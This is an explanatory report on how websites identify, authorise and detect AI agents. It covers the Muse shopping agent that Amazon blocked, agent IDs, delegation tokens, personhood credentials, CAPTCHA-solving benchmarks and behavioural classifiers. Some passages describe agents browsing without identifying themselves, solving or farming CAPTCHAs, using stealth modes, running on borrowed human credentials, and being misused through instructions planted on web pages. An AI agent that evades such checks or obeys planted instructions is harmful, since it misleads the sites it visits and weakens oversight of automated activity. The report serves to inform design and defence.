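None of this works if an operator sends out its agent without identification, as Meta did with Muse. Muse, a personal assistant launched on 8 September 2026, can read email, manage a calendar and shop for its user. Herrera (2026) reported in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by October. Amazon began blocking Muse from its store on the evening of 20 September, as Bishop (2026) first reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

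Amazon says that it first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse and that Meta declined. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon complained that Meta never disclosed that Muse would use the store, that the agent did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and keep customers' login details. Amazon compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and accept a restaurant's refusal to take part. Amazon also has an agent that buys from other shops, which it says identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*.

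Meta did not respond when Bloomberg, Business Insider and GeekWire asked for comment on the block. In its launch announcement, which predates the block, Meta said that passwords and payment methods go into secure storage, where Muse can use them but not see them. Digital Trends adds that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, and that a second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends online. These safeguards address Amazon's complaint about customer data, but they don't explain why Muse browses without identifying itself.

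Amazon requires only weak identification from agents. Its terms tell them to include a snippet of text in their web requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine likens this to stating one's name at an unmonitored door. Any other agent could copy the snippet, whereas only someone with Meta's private key could sign as Muse. But a signature would also have made Muse easier to block, so operators have a reason not to declare an agent that they expect a site to refuse.

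Amazon was able to block Muse anyway. According to the Infosecurity Magazine piece, Amazon did so by recognising patterns in the agent's traffic, which is an expensive and brittle substitute for a protocol that both companies support. Amazon's legal argument rests on the terms its customers accepted. A recent court ruling had weakened its case under federal anti-hacking law in a separate dispute with Perplexity, whose Comet browser can also shop for its users.

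Amazon also has money at stake, because advertising brings it $68.6 billion a year and an agent that goes straight to a product can bypass the advertisements. By late November the two companies were discussing a deal to let Muse into the store, according to unnamed people who spoke to Herrera. They were negotiating mainly over search results and advertising, and how Muse would connect to the store was one of several other issues still open. Both companies declined to comment.

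## Linking an agent to a responsible person

If Meta had signed Muse's requests, Amazon could have confirmed that they came from Meta, but not which user was behind each one or what that user had allowed. With only that information, a shop can respond to a fraudulent order by blocking every Muse user or absorbing the loss. A more targeted response requires a way to single out the agent or the person who sent it.

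### Identifiers for instances of AI systems

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed giving each instance of an AI system its own ID, much as each aircraft has a tail number. An instance is roughly one chat session, such as a single user's conversation with ChatGPT. They chose to identify instances because two instances of the same model can behave very differently, for example after an attacker has hijacked one of them.

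An ID consists of a unique string and attached information. In the simplest version, the string has the form `system:instance`, where `system` is the same for everyone who uses that system. For an early trial, Chan and colleagues suggest attaching the system card (the developer's description of the system and its risks), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that this one came from or created. They don't include the user's name, and think a user identifier may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, such as work on critical infrastructure.

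The deployer, the company that runs the system for its users, would issue an ID when a user opens a new chat and send it whenever the agent contacts an outside service. The service has to guard against someone altering the ID on the way, inventing one in the deployer's name, or attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and signatures deal with the first two. To prevent the third, the deployer has to bind the ID cryptographically to what the agent it was issued for sent.

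Chan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the example of a user whose agent runs a phone scam. The agent creates sub-agents, possibly through several deployers, and the telephone company records the ID behind every call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent, and its deployer looks up the user's account. But the police could probably have traced IP addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time. The scammer could also choose a deployer that doesn't issue IDs.

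An agent's user has little reason to volunteer an ID, so others would have to demand one. Governments could make banks ask for IDs before large transfers. Websites could limit how fast clients without an ID can send requests, which would restrain a machine more than a person. Large companies could refuse to deal with unidentified agents. Chan and colleagues would focus on large payments and on services that let an agent contact people, where screening for persuasion would apply. They recommend only limited experiments, in which agents without IDs could still use services.

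Chan and colleagues also concede that a forged ID could lead to an accusation against an innocent user who lacks the expertise to show what went wrong. People can also lend their IDs, and the attached information may be out of date, as when OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. The proposal is least developed for agents that people run themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites, but these agents have no deployer whose account records identify the user.

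### Agents that split and merge

Copying an agent's conversation so far produces a second agent with the same memory and instructions, and the two can then diverge. Chan and colleagues propose giving each branch a new ID linked to its ancestor. Agents can also merge, as when two users combine theirs into one that debates a question and reports to both. The merged agent would get its own ID, linked to both originals, because the originals may keep running.

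If an agent splits in two and every copy does the same, ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 instances, each with ten ancestors. If one of them sends spam and a website blocks its ID, the other 1,023 can still use the site, perhaps with the same instructions. Blocking every descendant of the original agent would stop them all, including any that now work for somebody else. The website can use the links between IDs to see which instances are related, but it still has to decide which of them to block.

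The links are also easy to break. A user can paste an old conversation into a new chat and get an agent with the same instructions and a clean record. Or a user can combine agents from two deployers in a private program, and neither deployer will see the result. Deployers could look for similarities between a user's conversations, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and think it may suit only high-stakes uses.

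A person is a more stable party to hold responsible than an agent, which can split into several instances or merge with others. If an agent splits into 1,024 instances and each carries proof of who sent it, a website can hold that person responsible without tracing which instance came from which.

### A chain of permission from user to service

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on existing protocols for connecting online services. With OAuth 2.0, a traveller can let a calendar app read flight bookings from an airline without giving the app the airline password. An extension, OpenID Connect, adds information about who the user is, supplied by an identity provider such as Google.

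Their version for agents uses three tokens, which are signed records that a service can check. The user logs in to the provider, which issues a user token *U*. The user then registers the agent and obtains an agent token *A*, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. Finally, the user signs a delegation token. In simplified form it is

*D* = (H(*U*), H(*A*), scope, expiry), with the signature σ = Sign(*sk*, *D*),

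where H is a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint of each token, and *sk* is the user's private key. The agent presents all this to the shop. The shop checks *U* and *A* with the provider, recomputes the two hashes, verifies the signature and confirms that the request is within the scope and the time limit. If the agent edits its spending limit, the signature fails. If someone attaches *D* to a different agent's token, H(*A*) no longer matches. The token can also name an address where the shop can check whether the user has withdrawn permission.

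With such a token, a shop could accept an agent's order for a £40 kettle and refuse its order for a £400 coffee machine. But ten copies of the agent, each with the same token and keys, could buy ten £40 kettles without any single purchase exceeding the limit, so somebody has to keep a running total. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that sets aside part of an overall limit before issuing a single-use credential. It sets the amount aside in one uninterruptible step, because otherwise two copies could check the balance at the same moment and both find enough left. If the copies use different shops, all the shops must consult whoever keeps the total, and that party learns about every purchase.

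Writing the scope is also difficult. Ordinary software can enforce a limit on which accounts, folders or websites an agent may use, but a request like "find me a good kettle" is much harder to turn into a rule. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's instructions into machine-readable limits for the user to approve. They acknowledge that users may miss mistakes, and that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page can't make the agent exceed its limits, but can still misuse whatever they allow. A valid token therefore shows that the user permitted this kind of act, but not that the user wanted this particular one. A token that permits an agent to send messages also doesn't show whether a given message is manipulative.

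South and colleagues relate their scheme to the law of agency, under which a person may be bound by what an outsider could reasonably think their representative was allowed to do. A signed delegation token would let the outsider check this instead of guessing. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott rejects the comparison in an article that Mik (2026) reviews in *A Warning on Agentic AI*. DeMott regards an AI agent as an instrument that its developer creates and its user deploys, and therefore as the legal agent of neither. Her view carries weight because she was the reporter for the restatement of agency law that South and colleagues cite. An example they give also fits her view. When Air Canada tried to disown what its chatbot had told a customer, the judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's infrastructure and held the company responsible. On either theory, a delegation token would be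 useful evidence of what the user had allowed.

### Pseudonyms that differ from one service to the next

A shop that bans an abusive customer needs to recognise that customer next time, but it doesn't need a name. If every service receives the same identifier, such as an email address, the services can combine their records. OpenID Connect has a remedy for this, the pairwise pseudonymous identifier, which is different for each pair of user and service. The provider can compute it as

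*p* = H(*k*, *u*, *s*),

where *u* is the user's account, *s* is the service and *k* is a secret that only the provider knows. The same inputs always give the same result, so the shop sees Ana as, say, 7f3a on every visit, whichever agent she sends. The bank sees her as c91e. The shop can ban 7f3a, but if it compares lists with the bank, nothing matches. Without the secret *k*, the shop could run every email address it knows through the hash function and see which one produced c91e.

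The ban works only while Ana has one account, because a second account would give her a different *u* and therefore different pseudonyms. A provider could prevent this by requiring a personhood credential, which shows that each account belongs to a distinct person.

South and colleagues recommend pairwise pseudonyms but warn that they add complexity. Under their scheme, a service needs Ana's public key to check her signature on the delegation token. If she used the same key everywhere, or her agent used the same ID, services could use it as a shared identifier and the pseudonyms would be useless. Some of the complexity would therefore come from giving Ana a different key, and her agent a different ID, for each service.

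Chan and colleagues proposed IDs that let different services report trouble with the same agent. Giving the agent a different ID at each service conflicts with that purpose, because only a party that knows all the IDs can link the reports. The deployer could do this and shut the agent down, but the services would depend on the deployer to act.

### Three proposals from 2026

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) introduced Trusted Agent Delegation on 5 November. Cloudflare is developing this framework with Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, a credential meant to show that its holder is human. Its central example is Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove who ordered it, since it dealt only with Ezra. If a bank notices one client guessing passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which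 locks out the other three. Biometric Update describes four levels of identification that a website could require, depending on the risk:

| Level | What the website can recognise | What it can do about one abusive client |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ezra only | Ban Ezra, and so all four clients |
| Session | One visit by one instance of the agent | End that visit, though the client can start another |
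| Account | The same client across visits | Ban that client and serve the other three |
| Unique | The same person everywhere, through a government ID or a credential such as World ID | Ban that person even under a new account |

Cloudflare customers with early access can already block one user of a shared agent through a hashed user ID. The rest is still a plan, and the two companies have given no timeline. They are forming a working group and intend to take well-defined problems to the IETF. Rijo (2026) notes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the coalition's members are unnamed and that the framework mainly concerns agents hosted remotely. It treats agents that run on a user's own computer, such as OpenClaw, separately.

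The partners have commercial reasons to favour this approach, since Cloudflare sells bot controls and the highest level could bring users to World ID. They doubt that the narrow permissions in South and colleagues' scheme will survive in the market, because consumers may prefer an agent without limits. Their framework relies more on recognising users and letting them build a reputation.

The x401 protocol from Proof, an identity company, is closer to South and colleagues' approach. According to the launch announcement on PYMNTS, a website asks the agent to prove whom it acts for and what that person approved. The agent passes the request to a wallet on the person's own device, which displays the terms and signs them if the person agrees. The agent can't change those terms afterwards or sign new ones, which also limits what a copied agent can do. But the person has to read and approve the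 terms, and the business can learn their verified legal identity. Proof says that x401 works with Muse, ChatGPT, Grok and Claude, but the announcement doesn't name any website that uses it.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on using existing standards such as OAuth to identify and authorise agents, and invited comments until April. The paper focused on agents that organisations use in their own systems, an easier case than a stranger's agent arriving at a public website.

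All these schemes would make it easier to show that a user authorised an action, which users may not welcome. Biometric Update cites a survey of 2,026 American adults by SEON, a fraud-prevention firm, in which 65% said they would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud. A signed approval could help that company, or the shop, shift the blame to the user.

### When an agent's identifier identifies its user

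A personal agent may book its user's medical appointments, travel and dinners, so a log of its activity can reveal a lot about the user's life. Chan and colleagues compare IDs to the cookies that websites use to follow visitors. They warn that advertisers and political actors could learn a user's preferences from a long-lived agent and try to influence the user through it. A deployer's records linking IDs to accounts could also leak, or a government could demand them. Some critics would therefore require IDs only for the agents of businesses and governments. That would protect ordinary users, but it would let a scammer avoid the requirement by calling his agent personal.

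Pairwise pseudonyms partly address this objection. They stop services from matching users by identifier, which is most of the protection a person needs when an agent only reads pages or posts under a screen name. They protect shoppers much less, because two shops that send parcels to Ana's flat and charge the same card can match her without any identifier from the provider.

Pseudonyms also don't hide Ana from the provider. In OpenID Connect, the provider takes part in each login, so it can see which services her agent uses. South and colleagues call this a potential single point of surveillance and suggest verifiable credentials as an alternative. Ana would hold a signed credential and show only the necessary parts of it, without the issuer having to take part each time. However, withdrawing a credential requires extra machinery, which OpenID Connect already has.

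Someone must be able to link a pseudonym to a person to find who is responsible for a serious crime. The rules can require a court order for this and divide the records between several organisations, but a government that ignores the rules could make the same link. The highest level of Trusted Agent Delegation provides no pairwise protection if it uses one persistent identifier everywhere.

Pseudonyms protect privacy least when a screener reads the messages. If Ana's agent writes to a clinic about her test results, the message may reveal who she is even if it carries a pseudonym. Some people rely on agents because they can't use a website directly, and the screener would read more of their correspondence than of anyone else's. Pseudonyms would also hide some of the abuse that screening is supposed to find. Someone who uses one agent to post the same opinion on fifty forums would look like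 fifty unrelated users to the forums, and only the provider could see that they were one person.

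## Having people prove they are human

Signatures, IDs and delegation tokens identify only agents whose operators want them identified. The opposite approach exempts people from screening if they prove they are human, and treats everything else as possibly machine-made. An operator then can't pass an agent off as a person just by omitting a signature, and must also obtain a person's proof.

### CAPTCHAs

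The oldest proof of this kind on the web is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Luis von Ahn and three other computer scientists set out the idea in a 2003 paper. Early CAPTCHAs asked visitors to copy out distorted letters, but by 2014 automated tools could do this with over 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). Websites moved on to asking visitors to pick out photographs, slide puzzle pieces into place, or tick a box while the site tracks their behavior.

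Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with attacks that other researchers had published:

| Type of CAPTCHA | People's time (seconds) | People's accuracy | Bots' time (seconds) | Bots' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA, tick box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
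| hCaptcha, pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |

Comparing people with bots in this way is a little unfair to people. For distorted text, "accuracy" is how often people who saw the same puzzle gave the same answer, and average agreement rose from 65% to 85% when Searles and colleagues ignored capitalization. The bots' figures also come from separate attacks on separate kinds of puzzle, whereas a general-purpose agent has to solve whatever kind a page presents.

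*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general agents on ten kinds of CAPTCHA in a simulated browser. On uncluttered pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the CAPTCHAs, and four of the eight agents copied distorted text without a mistake. On harder versions of five of the puzzle types, Opus's score dropped to 62%. In another test, a correct answer counted only if the agent reached it by a plausible series of clicks and drags. Opus's score fell from 88% to 24% on the same types of puzzle, and the best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%.

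The main comparison has no human score, so people may also fail some of the hard puzzles. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved 93.3% of the modern puzzles, and every agent tested did far worse. According to *COGNITION* (2025), models already solved simple picture-matching puzzles reliably and cheaply, but had trouble with puzzles that require precise positions, ordering or counting. Website designers could concentrate on those weaknesses for now. But AI companies have released stronger models since these tests, and the weaknesses may disappear, as the earlier weakness at reading distorted text did.

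An agent that fails can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 45% chance of success, the chance of passing within three attempts is 1 − 0.55³, or about 83%. The operator can also send the puzzle to a CAPTCHA farm, where people solve puzzles for pay. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) puts the price at a fraction of a cent per puzzle.

CAPTCHAs take time and frustrate people. Searles and colleagues found that solving time rose by 0.09 seconds for each year of a participant's age. In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end, although they were being paid. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 users, concluded that websites should stop using reCAPTCHA v2, the version with the tick box.

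### Device attestation and Privacy Pass

A website can ask for proof of a genuine device instead of a solved puzzle. Many phones and laptops hold a private key in a secure chip, and a signature made with that key can show that a request came from real hardware running approved software. But if a phone sent the same signed identity to every website, those websites could use it to track the owner. Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024, avoids this by exchanging the proof for tokens that nobody can trace to a device.

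Apple has built a version called Private Access Tokens into iPhones and Macs since 2022. Apple is the attester, which checks the device, and companies such as Cloudflare and Fastly are issuers, which sign the tokens. The issuer has a public key (*n*, *e*) and a private key *d*. All the arithmetic is modulo *n*, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. In simplified form, a visit goes like this:

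1. The website sends a challenge that names an issuer it trusts.
2. The phone creates a random token *m* tied to that challenge, picks a random number *r*, and computes *b* = H(*m*) · *r*^*e*. Multiplying by *r*^*e* hides, or "blinds", the token.
3. The phone proves to the attester that it is genuine, and the attester lets *b* through to the issuer.
4. The issuer signs *b* without knowing what it contains, by computing *b*^*d*. Because *e* and *d* cancel out, the result is H(*m*)^*d* · *r*.
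5. The phone divides by *r*, which leaves the signature σ = H(*m*)^*d*, and sends *m* and σ to the website.
6. The website checks that σ^*e* = H(*m*).

A small example shows why the issuer can't link the token to the request. Let *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and suppose that H(*m*) = 5 and *r* = 2. The phone computes 5 · 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder after division by 33, so *b* = 7. The issuer computes 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28, and returns that. The phone divides it by 2 to get σ = 14. The website computes 14³, which leaves a remainder of 5, and accepts the token because this matches H(*m*). The issuer saw only the 7, which a phone with H(*m*) = 10 and *r* = 16 would also have sent. Any request could have produced any token, so even unlimited computing power would not help the issuer match them. The issuer could still guess from timing if only one phone asked for a token in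 a given minute, or cheat by using a different key for each user.

The token shows the website that an approved attester vouched for a device. The attester may also check that the device's account is in good standing and limit how many tokens the device gets, so a large bot operation has to buy many devices. But the token does not show that a person is using the device. An agent that controls the browser on its user's Mac can get the same tokens as the user, and one person with ten phones looks like ten people.

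### Why Google withdrew Web Environment Integrity

In 2023 four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let any website request proof of the device and software a browser was running on. The browser would pass the request to an attester, such as Google Play on an Android phone. The attester would return a signed verdict, tied to that request so that nobody could reuse it. The engineers wanted to help websites detect bots, fake advertising views and cheating in games.

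Mozilla, Brave and Vivaldi, which make competing browsers, objected because websites could have turned away any browser or operating system that the attesters did not recognise, including new and user-modified ones. Critics also doubted that Google, which makes the most widely used browser and sells advertising, should help decide which software was trustworthy. The engineers had suggested that browsers withhold the verdict on a small random share of visits, so that no site could insist on having it. This would have protected unusual browsers, but sites would also have had to admit bots that lacked a verdict.

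In November 2023 Google said the Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal. Google planned a narrower tool instead, for media embedded in Android apps. Apple's tokens do a similar job but caused less outcry, probably because Safari's smaller market share makes it impractical for most websites to turn away users of other browsers.

### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is meant to stop someone from posing as many people. Adler and colleagues define it as a credential that shows its holder is a real person with no other credential from the same issuer, and reveals nothing else. The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. A government could issue credentials to everyone with a tax number, for example, and British Columbia already issues something similar. Adler, then at OpenAI, and his colleagues took no position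 on which kind of issuer is best.

Cryptographers can build such a credential in several ways. In one common design, Ana shows the issuer her passport, and the issuer checks that she has not enrolled before. Her phone generates a secret *k* and gives the issuer only the fingerprint H(*k*), which the issuer adds to a public list. When she joins website *s*, her phone computes a pseudonym

*p* = H(*k*, *s*)

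and sends it with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing more. Here the statement is that *p* comes from the website's name and a secret whose fingerprint is on the list. The website doesn't learn which fingerprint. Ana has only one *p* for each website, so the site can refuse her a second account.

These work like the pairwise pseudonyms in OpenID Connect, except that only Ana's phone holds *k*, so the issuer can't work out her pseudonyms even if it compares records with the websites. A site can allow three accounts per person by numbering them, with *p* = H(*k*, *s*, *i*) for *i* = 1, 2 and 3, and it can't tell that the three accounts belong to one person.

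Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist, so that no single organisation can shut somebody out of the internet, but this also lets one person hold more accounts. If a website accepts five issuers and allows three accounts per credential, one person can have fifteen accounts that look like fifteen people. Adler and colleagues accept this because the number is still bounded, whereas email addresses and phone numbers are easy to collect in bulk.

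Theft is harder to deal with. If someone steals Ana's phone, the issuer has to cancel her credential and give her a new one. Adler and colleagues also want credentials to expire, or holders to re-authenticate regularly, for instance by showing the passport again, so that a stolen credential stops working even if nobody reports it. Quick replacement makes theft less profitable, but they note that it can also undermine the limit of one credential per person. In the design above, a new credential means a new *k*, and therefore a new pseudonym everywhere, so a banned forum user could report his phone stolen and rejoin without being recognized. The issuer could prevent this by keeping a copy of *k* and restoring it, but it could then compute all his pseudonyms.

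Issuers also need oversight. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, and the cryptography would not reveal it. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, whose posts would then carry less weight. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits but leave open how users without expertise in cryptography could confirm that an issuer keeps its promises.

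### World ID

World ID, from Tools for Humanity, is the largest attempt so far to let people prove they are human. A person looks into the Orb, a spherical camera that scans the iris and turns the image into a code. According to Biometric Update's *World ID, Dock deconstruct decentralized identity model for age of bots*, the system splits the code into pieces and distributes them among several parties, who can jointly check whether they have seen it before. If the code is new, the person gets a credential, which they can later use to prove they are enrolled without revealing which enrolled person they are.

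Biometric Update reports that Tools for Humanity counts more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person. The in-person figure, about one person in 400 worldwide, matters more here because only an in-person scan gives the assurance that Adler and colleagues describe. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* mentions 450 million sign-ups, but this is so far above the company's own number that it probably counts uses, not people.

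Regulators have objected to how World collects its data. In March 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered a temporary halt after complaints that the company told people too little, scanned minors and did not let people withdraw their consent. Two months later Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told it to stop scanning faces and irises there because the collection was unnecessary and excessive. In January 2025 Brazil's regulator banned World's cryptocurrency payments to people who enrolled, because they could compromise free consent. Such payments also raise a concern about resale, since someone who enrols for a small payment may sell the credential for another.

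In December 2024 a regulator in Bavaria ordered World to let people have their data erased. This is hard to reconcile with limiting each person to one credential, because the system can only recognise somebody who enrols twice if it keeps some data about everyone who has enrolled. If it deletes all of a person's data, that person can enrol again and get new pseudonyms, free of any earlier bans.

Tools for Humanity has since laid off staff and plans to shrink its operations in most countries. It will charge the apps that check its credentials and adapt the Orb for self-service. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that the company also has new products for businesses, including tools for banks that combine liveness checks with verification of AI agents. A liveness check is meant to confirm that a camera is filming a living person and not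 a recording or a fake. Tiago Sada, the company's chief product officer, concedes that AI is overcoming such checks too, sometimes within a year of their introduction.

### Reddit's checks and the European wallet

Reddit announced a much lighter check in March 2026. It applies only to accounts that look automated, for example because they post unusually fast, so an agent that posts at a human pace may never face it. Users can pass with a passkey, Face ID or an outside service such as World ID, according to Jacobs in *Reddit cracks down on bots with new labels and human verification*. Reddit will ask for government ID only where the law requires it.

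A passkey is a private key on a phone, computer or security key that typically signs a login after the user touches a sensor, enters a PIN or looks at a camera. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, likes passkeys because "a human has to touch or do or look at something", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*. A passkey is weaker evidence than a personhood credential because one person can create passkeys for a hundred accounts, and a program can imitate the device holding the key unless the site also requires proof of the hardware. Still, the check makes automation more awkward and preserves the anonymity Reddit's users expect.

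A 2024 EU regulation requires each member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that holds official credentials and lets people show only part of them. Using it is voluntary, but the largest online platforms will have to accept it from users who want to log in with it. Since governments have already checked who the holders are, proof of personhood could spread much faster through the wallet than through iris scans.

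But it does not yet meet the privacy requirement set by Adler and colleagues. Cryptographers who reviewed the design in 2024 objected that it relied on ordinary signatures, which an issuer and a website could match by comparing records. Giving each user a stock of single-use credentials stops websites from matching them with one another, but an issuer and a website could still do so because the issuer has seen every credential it signed.

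### Lending a credential to an agent

All these proofs are tied to a device or a person, and none shows whether a person wrote a particular message. A personhood credential shows that a distinct person enrolled and that whoever now controls the credential chose to present it. If Ana lets an agent post from her verified account, the website gets the same proof as if she had typed the post herself. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who hands a verified dating profile to an agent and tells it to run a scam.

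Lending a credential is sometimes legitimate. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch openly for their assistants, and in March World introduced AgentKit, which lets agents act on behalf of verified humans. Huffman wants to know whether a person is using Reddit "regardless of the tooling". This may be enough for a website that needs someone to hold responsible, but it isn't enough for a regime that exempts human communication from screening, because the credential would exempt the agent's messages along with Ana's.

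A market in verified accounts is also likely. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in account registrations was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. They expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a credential can verify an unlimited number of accounts. People in these farms would pass the check and then hand the account to a machine.

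Their main remedy is to limit what each credential can do, which works well against large numbers of fake people. In 2017 bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on internet regulation. If the agency had counted only one comment per credential, an operator would have needed almost as many credentials as World has issued in person to get that many comments counted.

Limits work less well when the concern is what a machine says. Suppose a forum allows 100 messages a day because its busiest members write that many, while a typical member writes five. An agent using a borrowed credential can send 100 a day, and an operator with 1,000 borrowed credentials can send 100,000, all exempt from screening. A lower limit would restrict the busiest members first. An agent that spends a month winning the trust of one lonely person needs only one credential and a few messages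 a day.

If a website regularly asks for a new scan of the enrolled person's face or iris, a buyer can't use a credential for long after its seller has gone. With monthly checks, though, the seller can return once a month for another payment. Checking every message would require the holder to be there each time, but someone paid to approve a thousand machine-written drafts a day would spend only 50 minutes on checks if each took three seconds, about the quickest time Searles and colleagues measured for a tick box. Such frequent checks would also annoy everyone who writes their own messages, and many of the paid volunteers in that study gave up when asked to do less.

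Even a perfect check before every message would prove only that Ana approved the message. To show that she wrote it, the website would have to watch her type, and even then she could be copying an agent's words from another screen.

The third remedy is revocation. A website can suspend the pseudonym of anyone caught lending a credential, and the suspension hurts more than a ban does today because that person can't register again. This should deter people who value their accounts, but will do little against someone who enrolled only for the payment and has no use for the site. As with pairwise pseudonyms, a ban on one forum doesn't carry over to the next, and here not even the issuer could extend it without making the credential traceable.

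Adler and colleagues say that websites which forbid people to lend their credentials will need ways to spot machine-like behaviour, such as an account that is active at all hours. Websites that use credentials therefore still depend on detectors, and the detectors' mistakes become more harmful. A person whom a website wrongly bans today can open another account, but could not do so under a strict limit of one account per person.

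## Detecting undeclared agents by browser and behaviour

When a visitor presents neither a signature nor a credential, a website has to judge from the visit itself whether the visitor is a person or an agent. Several research groups tested classifiers for this in 2026, and their best ones made almost no mistakes. But the tests included few people, and most of the agents had already appeared in the classifiers' training data.

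### The traces a visit leaves

A website first receives the visitor's network address, which shows whether the request came from a home connection, a university or a data centre. Reputation services record addresses linked to abuse. The browser then opens an encrypted connection by sending a list of the encryption methods and options it supports. This list is a rough fingerprint of the software because different programs send different lists.

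After the page loads, a script on it can read the screen size, fonts, time zone, plug-ins and number of processor cores that the browser reports. Many computers share any one of these values, but the combination, known as a browser fingerprint, is much more distinctive.

The script can also time how long the visitor holds each key and how soon they press the next, measure each burst of scrolling, and track the pointer between clicks. Contradictions between signals are useful too. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V, where a Mac user would press Cmd+V.

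### Agents in the user's own browser

An agent that runs on a company's servers has its own IP address and browser. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, which made it easy to recognise. Claude for Chrome instead runs as an extension in the user's own browser, so its requests come from the user's IP address, with the user's fonts, time zone and screen size.

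Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, measured how much each kind of evidence contributes. They trained classifiers to tell apart people, six agents and three conventional tools for automating browsers, and scored them with F1. This score combines precision *P*, the share of sessions assigned to a class that really belong to it, with recall *R*, which is the classifier's sensitivity to that class. The formula is

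F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

and a perfect classifier scores 1. The overall F1 was 0.54 using network addresses, 0.42 using the lists of encryption methods, 0.93 using browser properties, and 0.99 using all three. Agents on the researchers' own machines were hard to separate by address or encryption because they shared a connection, and often a browser, with the human visitors. Some agents in the cloud were hard to place as well. The standard cloud version of Browser Use and its competitor Skyvern mostly arrived through home internet connections, and only 1–2% of their addresses looked like data centres.

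The 0.93 is weak evidence that browser properties work even for local agents, because the human data consisted of 40 visits that the researchers made themselves on two Linux machines. With so few configurations, small differences in how each tool set up the browser were enough to identify it. Those differences would probably be less distinctive among thousands of visitors with different computers.

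Some products offer a "stealth" mode to avoid detection. Fayolle and colleagues found that these modes often made agents easier to spot, because the altered properties contradicted one another.

### Seven agents and 56 students

When an agent shares its user's IP address and browser, the remaining evidence is its behaviour. To measure this, Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for keyboards, and posting a summary of a forum discussion. Each visitor got a separate copy of the site at a random web address, so the researchers knew which visitor had produced each session.

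The study ran seven agents 1,000 times each. Five were commercial products (OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and Manus) and two were open-source programs (Browser Use and Skyvern). For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the tasks on their own computers, which gave 546 human sessions.

The students left an average of 120 milliseconds between keystrokes, with a lot of variation, while the agents that typed left between 0.6 and 9.5 milliseconds. Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT Agent pasted their text instead. Claude normally filled in fields without pressing any keys, but typed when instructed to. The agents scrolled in jumps, and their pointers appeared where they were about to click, whereas the students' pointers moved continuously.

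Wang and colleagues described each session with 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones. They trained classifiers on 80% of the sessions and tested them on the other 20%. In a harder test, they trained on two tasks and tested on the third:

| Evidence used | F1, all three tasks in training | F1, forum new | F1, flights new | F1, shopping new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser properties | 0.82 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
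| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

These scores cover eight classes (the seven agents and the students), so mistaking Claude for Atlas counts as an error just as mistaking Claude for a student does. The browser-only classifier's main errors were confusing one agent with another, because Atlas, Claude and Browser Use had identical fingerprints on the researchers' Mac. Such errors would matter little to a site that only needs to tell agents from humans.

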